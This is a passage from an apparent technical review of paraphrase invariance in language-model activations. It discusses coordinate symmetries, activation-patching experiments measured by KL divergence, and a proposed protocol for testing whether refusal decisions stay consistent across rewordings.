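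*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) describes the general case, in which any invertible matrix can transform the queries as long as a matching inverse transforms the keys. A common way of encoding word order restricts the choice of matrices. These transformations form a group, and the model's output is exactly invariant under it. But they only change the coordinates, like switching from centimetres to inches. Even a model with random weights has this symmetry, and so does one that answers every paraphrase differently, so finding such a group in a model doesn't show how the model treats rewordings.

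Some measurements still depend on the choice of coordinates. The queries (2, 1) and (1, 2) have a cosine similarity of 0.8. If we multiply the first number of every query by ten and divide the first number of every key by ten, the model behaves as before, but the similarity rises to 0.99. Yao and colleagues conclude that a quantity that changes in this way describes one choice of weights, not the function that the model computes. A high cosine similarity between the queries of two paraphrases is therefore poor evidence of invariance.

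This particular change doesn't affect the activations that one layer passes to the next, and those are the activations both studies of directions measured. The ratio λ is also fairly robust, because an invertible linear change of coordinates doesn't alter its largest values, except through the constant in the denominator.

### From similar activations to equal behaviour

Even when a sound measure of distance puts two activations close together, the model may behave differently on them. Suppose two wordings give the nearly identical activations (100, 0.1) and (100, −0.1). If a later layer multiplies the second number by 50 to get a score for refusing, the scores are 5 and −5, which a sigmoid converts to refusal probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7%. Conversely, a large difference is harmless if no later layer uses it. In Irpan and colleagues' experiments, training on output tokens made answers more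 alike while the activations moved further apart.

Testing whether later layers use a difference requires changing the activations and observing the output. Dasgupta and colleagues replaced one part of an anchor's activation at the last token with the same part from another text, then ran the remaining layers. They measured the change in the next-token probabilities by KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same. The table gives the range over the nine models.

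| Part replaced | Source of the replacement | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant part | Paraphrase | 0.034–0.052 |
| Invariant part | Altered version of the anchor | 0.337–0.427 |
| Nuisance part | Paraphrase | 0.118–0.149 |
| Nuisance part | Altered version of the anchor | 0.109–0.138 |

As expected, replacing the invariant part has a much larger effect when the meaning differs than between paraphrases. But for paraphrases, replacing the nuisance part has about three times the effect of replacing the invariant part. The later layers evidently use differences that the decomposition classifies as wording. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that the nuisance part probably still contains some information about meaning.

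Whether this affects a decision depends on which tokens become more or less likely. A divergence of 0.13 could come from a shift in probability between two equally good opening words, or from a drop in the probability of a refusal from 50% to 26%.

Ahtesham and Zhong tested their atoms in a similar way. They took the activation of an altered sentence and removed the contributions of up to 32 atoms that distinguished it from the anchor. With all 32 removed, the output typically moved 7% to 29% of the way towards the anchor's output, depending on the model. Removing equally large contributions along other atoms had almost no effect, so the selected atoms do influence the output. But most of the difference in output remained, possibly in part because they changed only the last token's activation, while later layers could still draw on the altered word.

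A test of invariance for refusals would have to measure the refusals themselves:

1. Choose pairs of wordings that should get the same decision, and record the refusal rate for each.
2. Run the model on the first wording, but replace the part of the activations under study with the corresponding part from the second. Do this at every token that later layers can draw on, after matching up the tokens of the two wordings.
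3. Let the model complete its reply, and repeat this often enough to estimate the new refusal rate.
4. Compare the change with that from random replacements of the same size, and with that from a request that deserves a different decision.

If the refusal rate stays the same in step 3 but changes for the request that deserves a different decision, later layers probably don't use the replaced difference between the two wordings to decide whether to refuse. The researcher should also replace several parts together, because two effects can cancel each other out. Like a test of outputs, this test covers only the pairs and layers tried. But it can reveal a route that a test of outputs might miss, such as the attention heads that still carried cues to the answer after consistency training.
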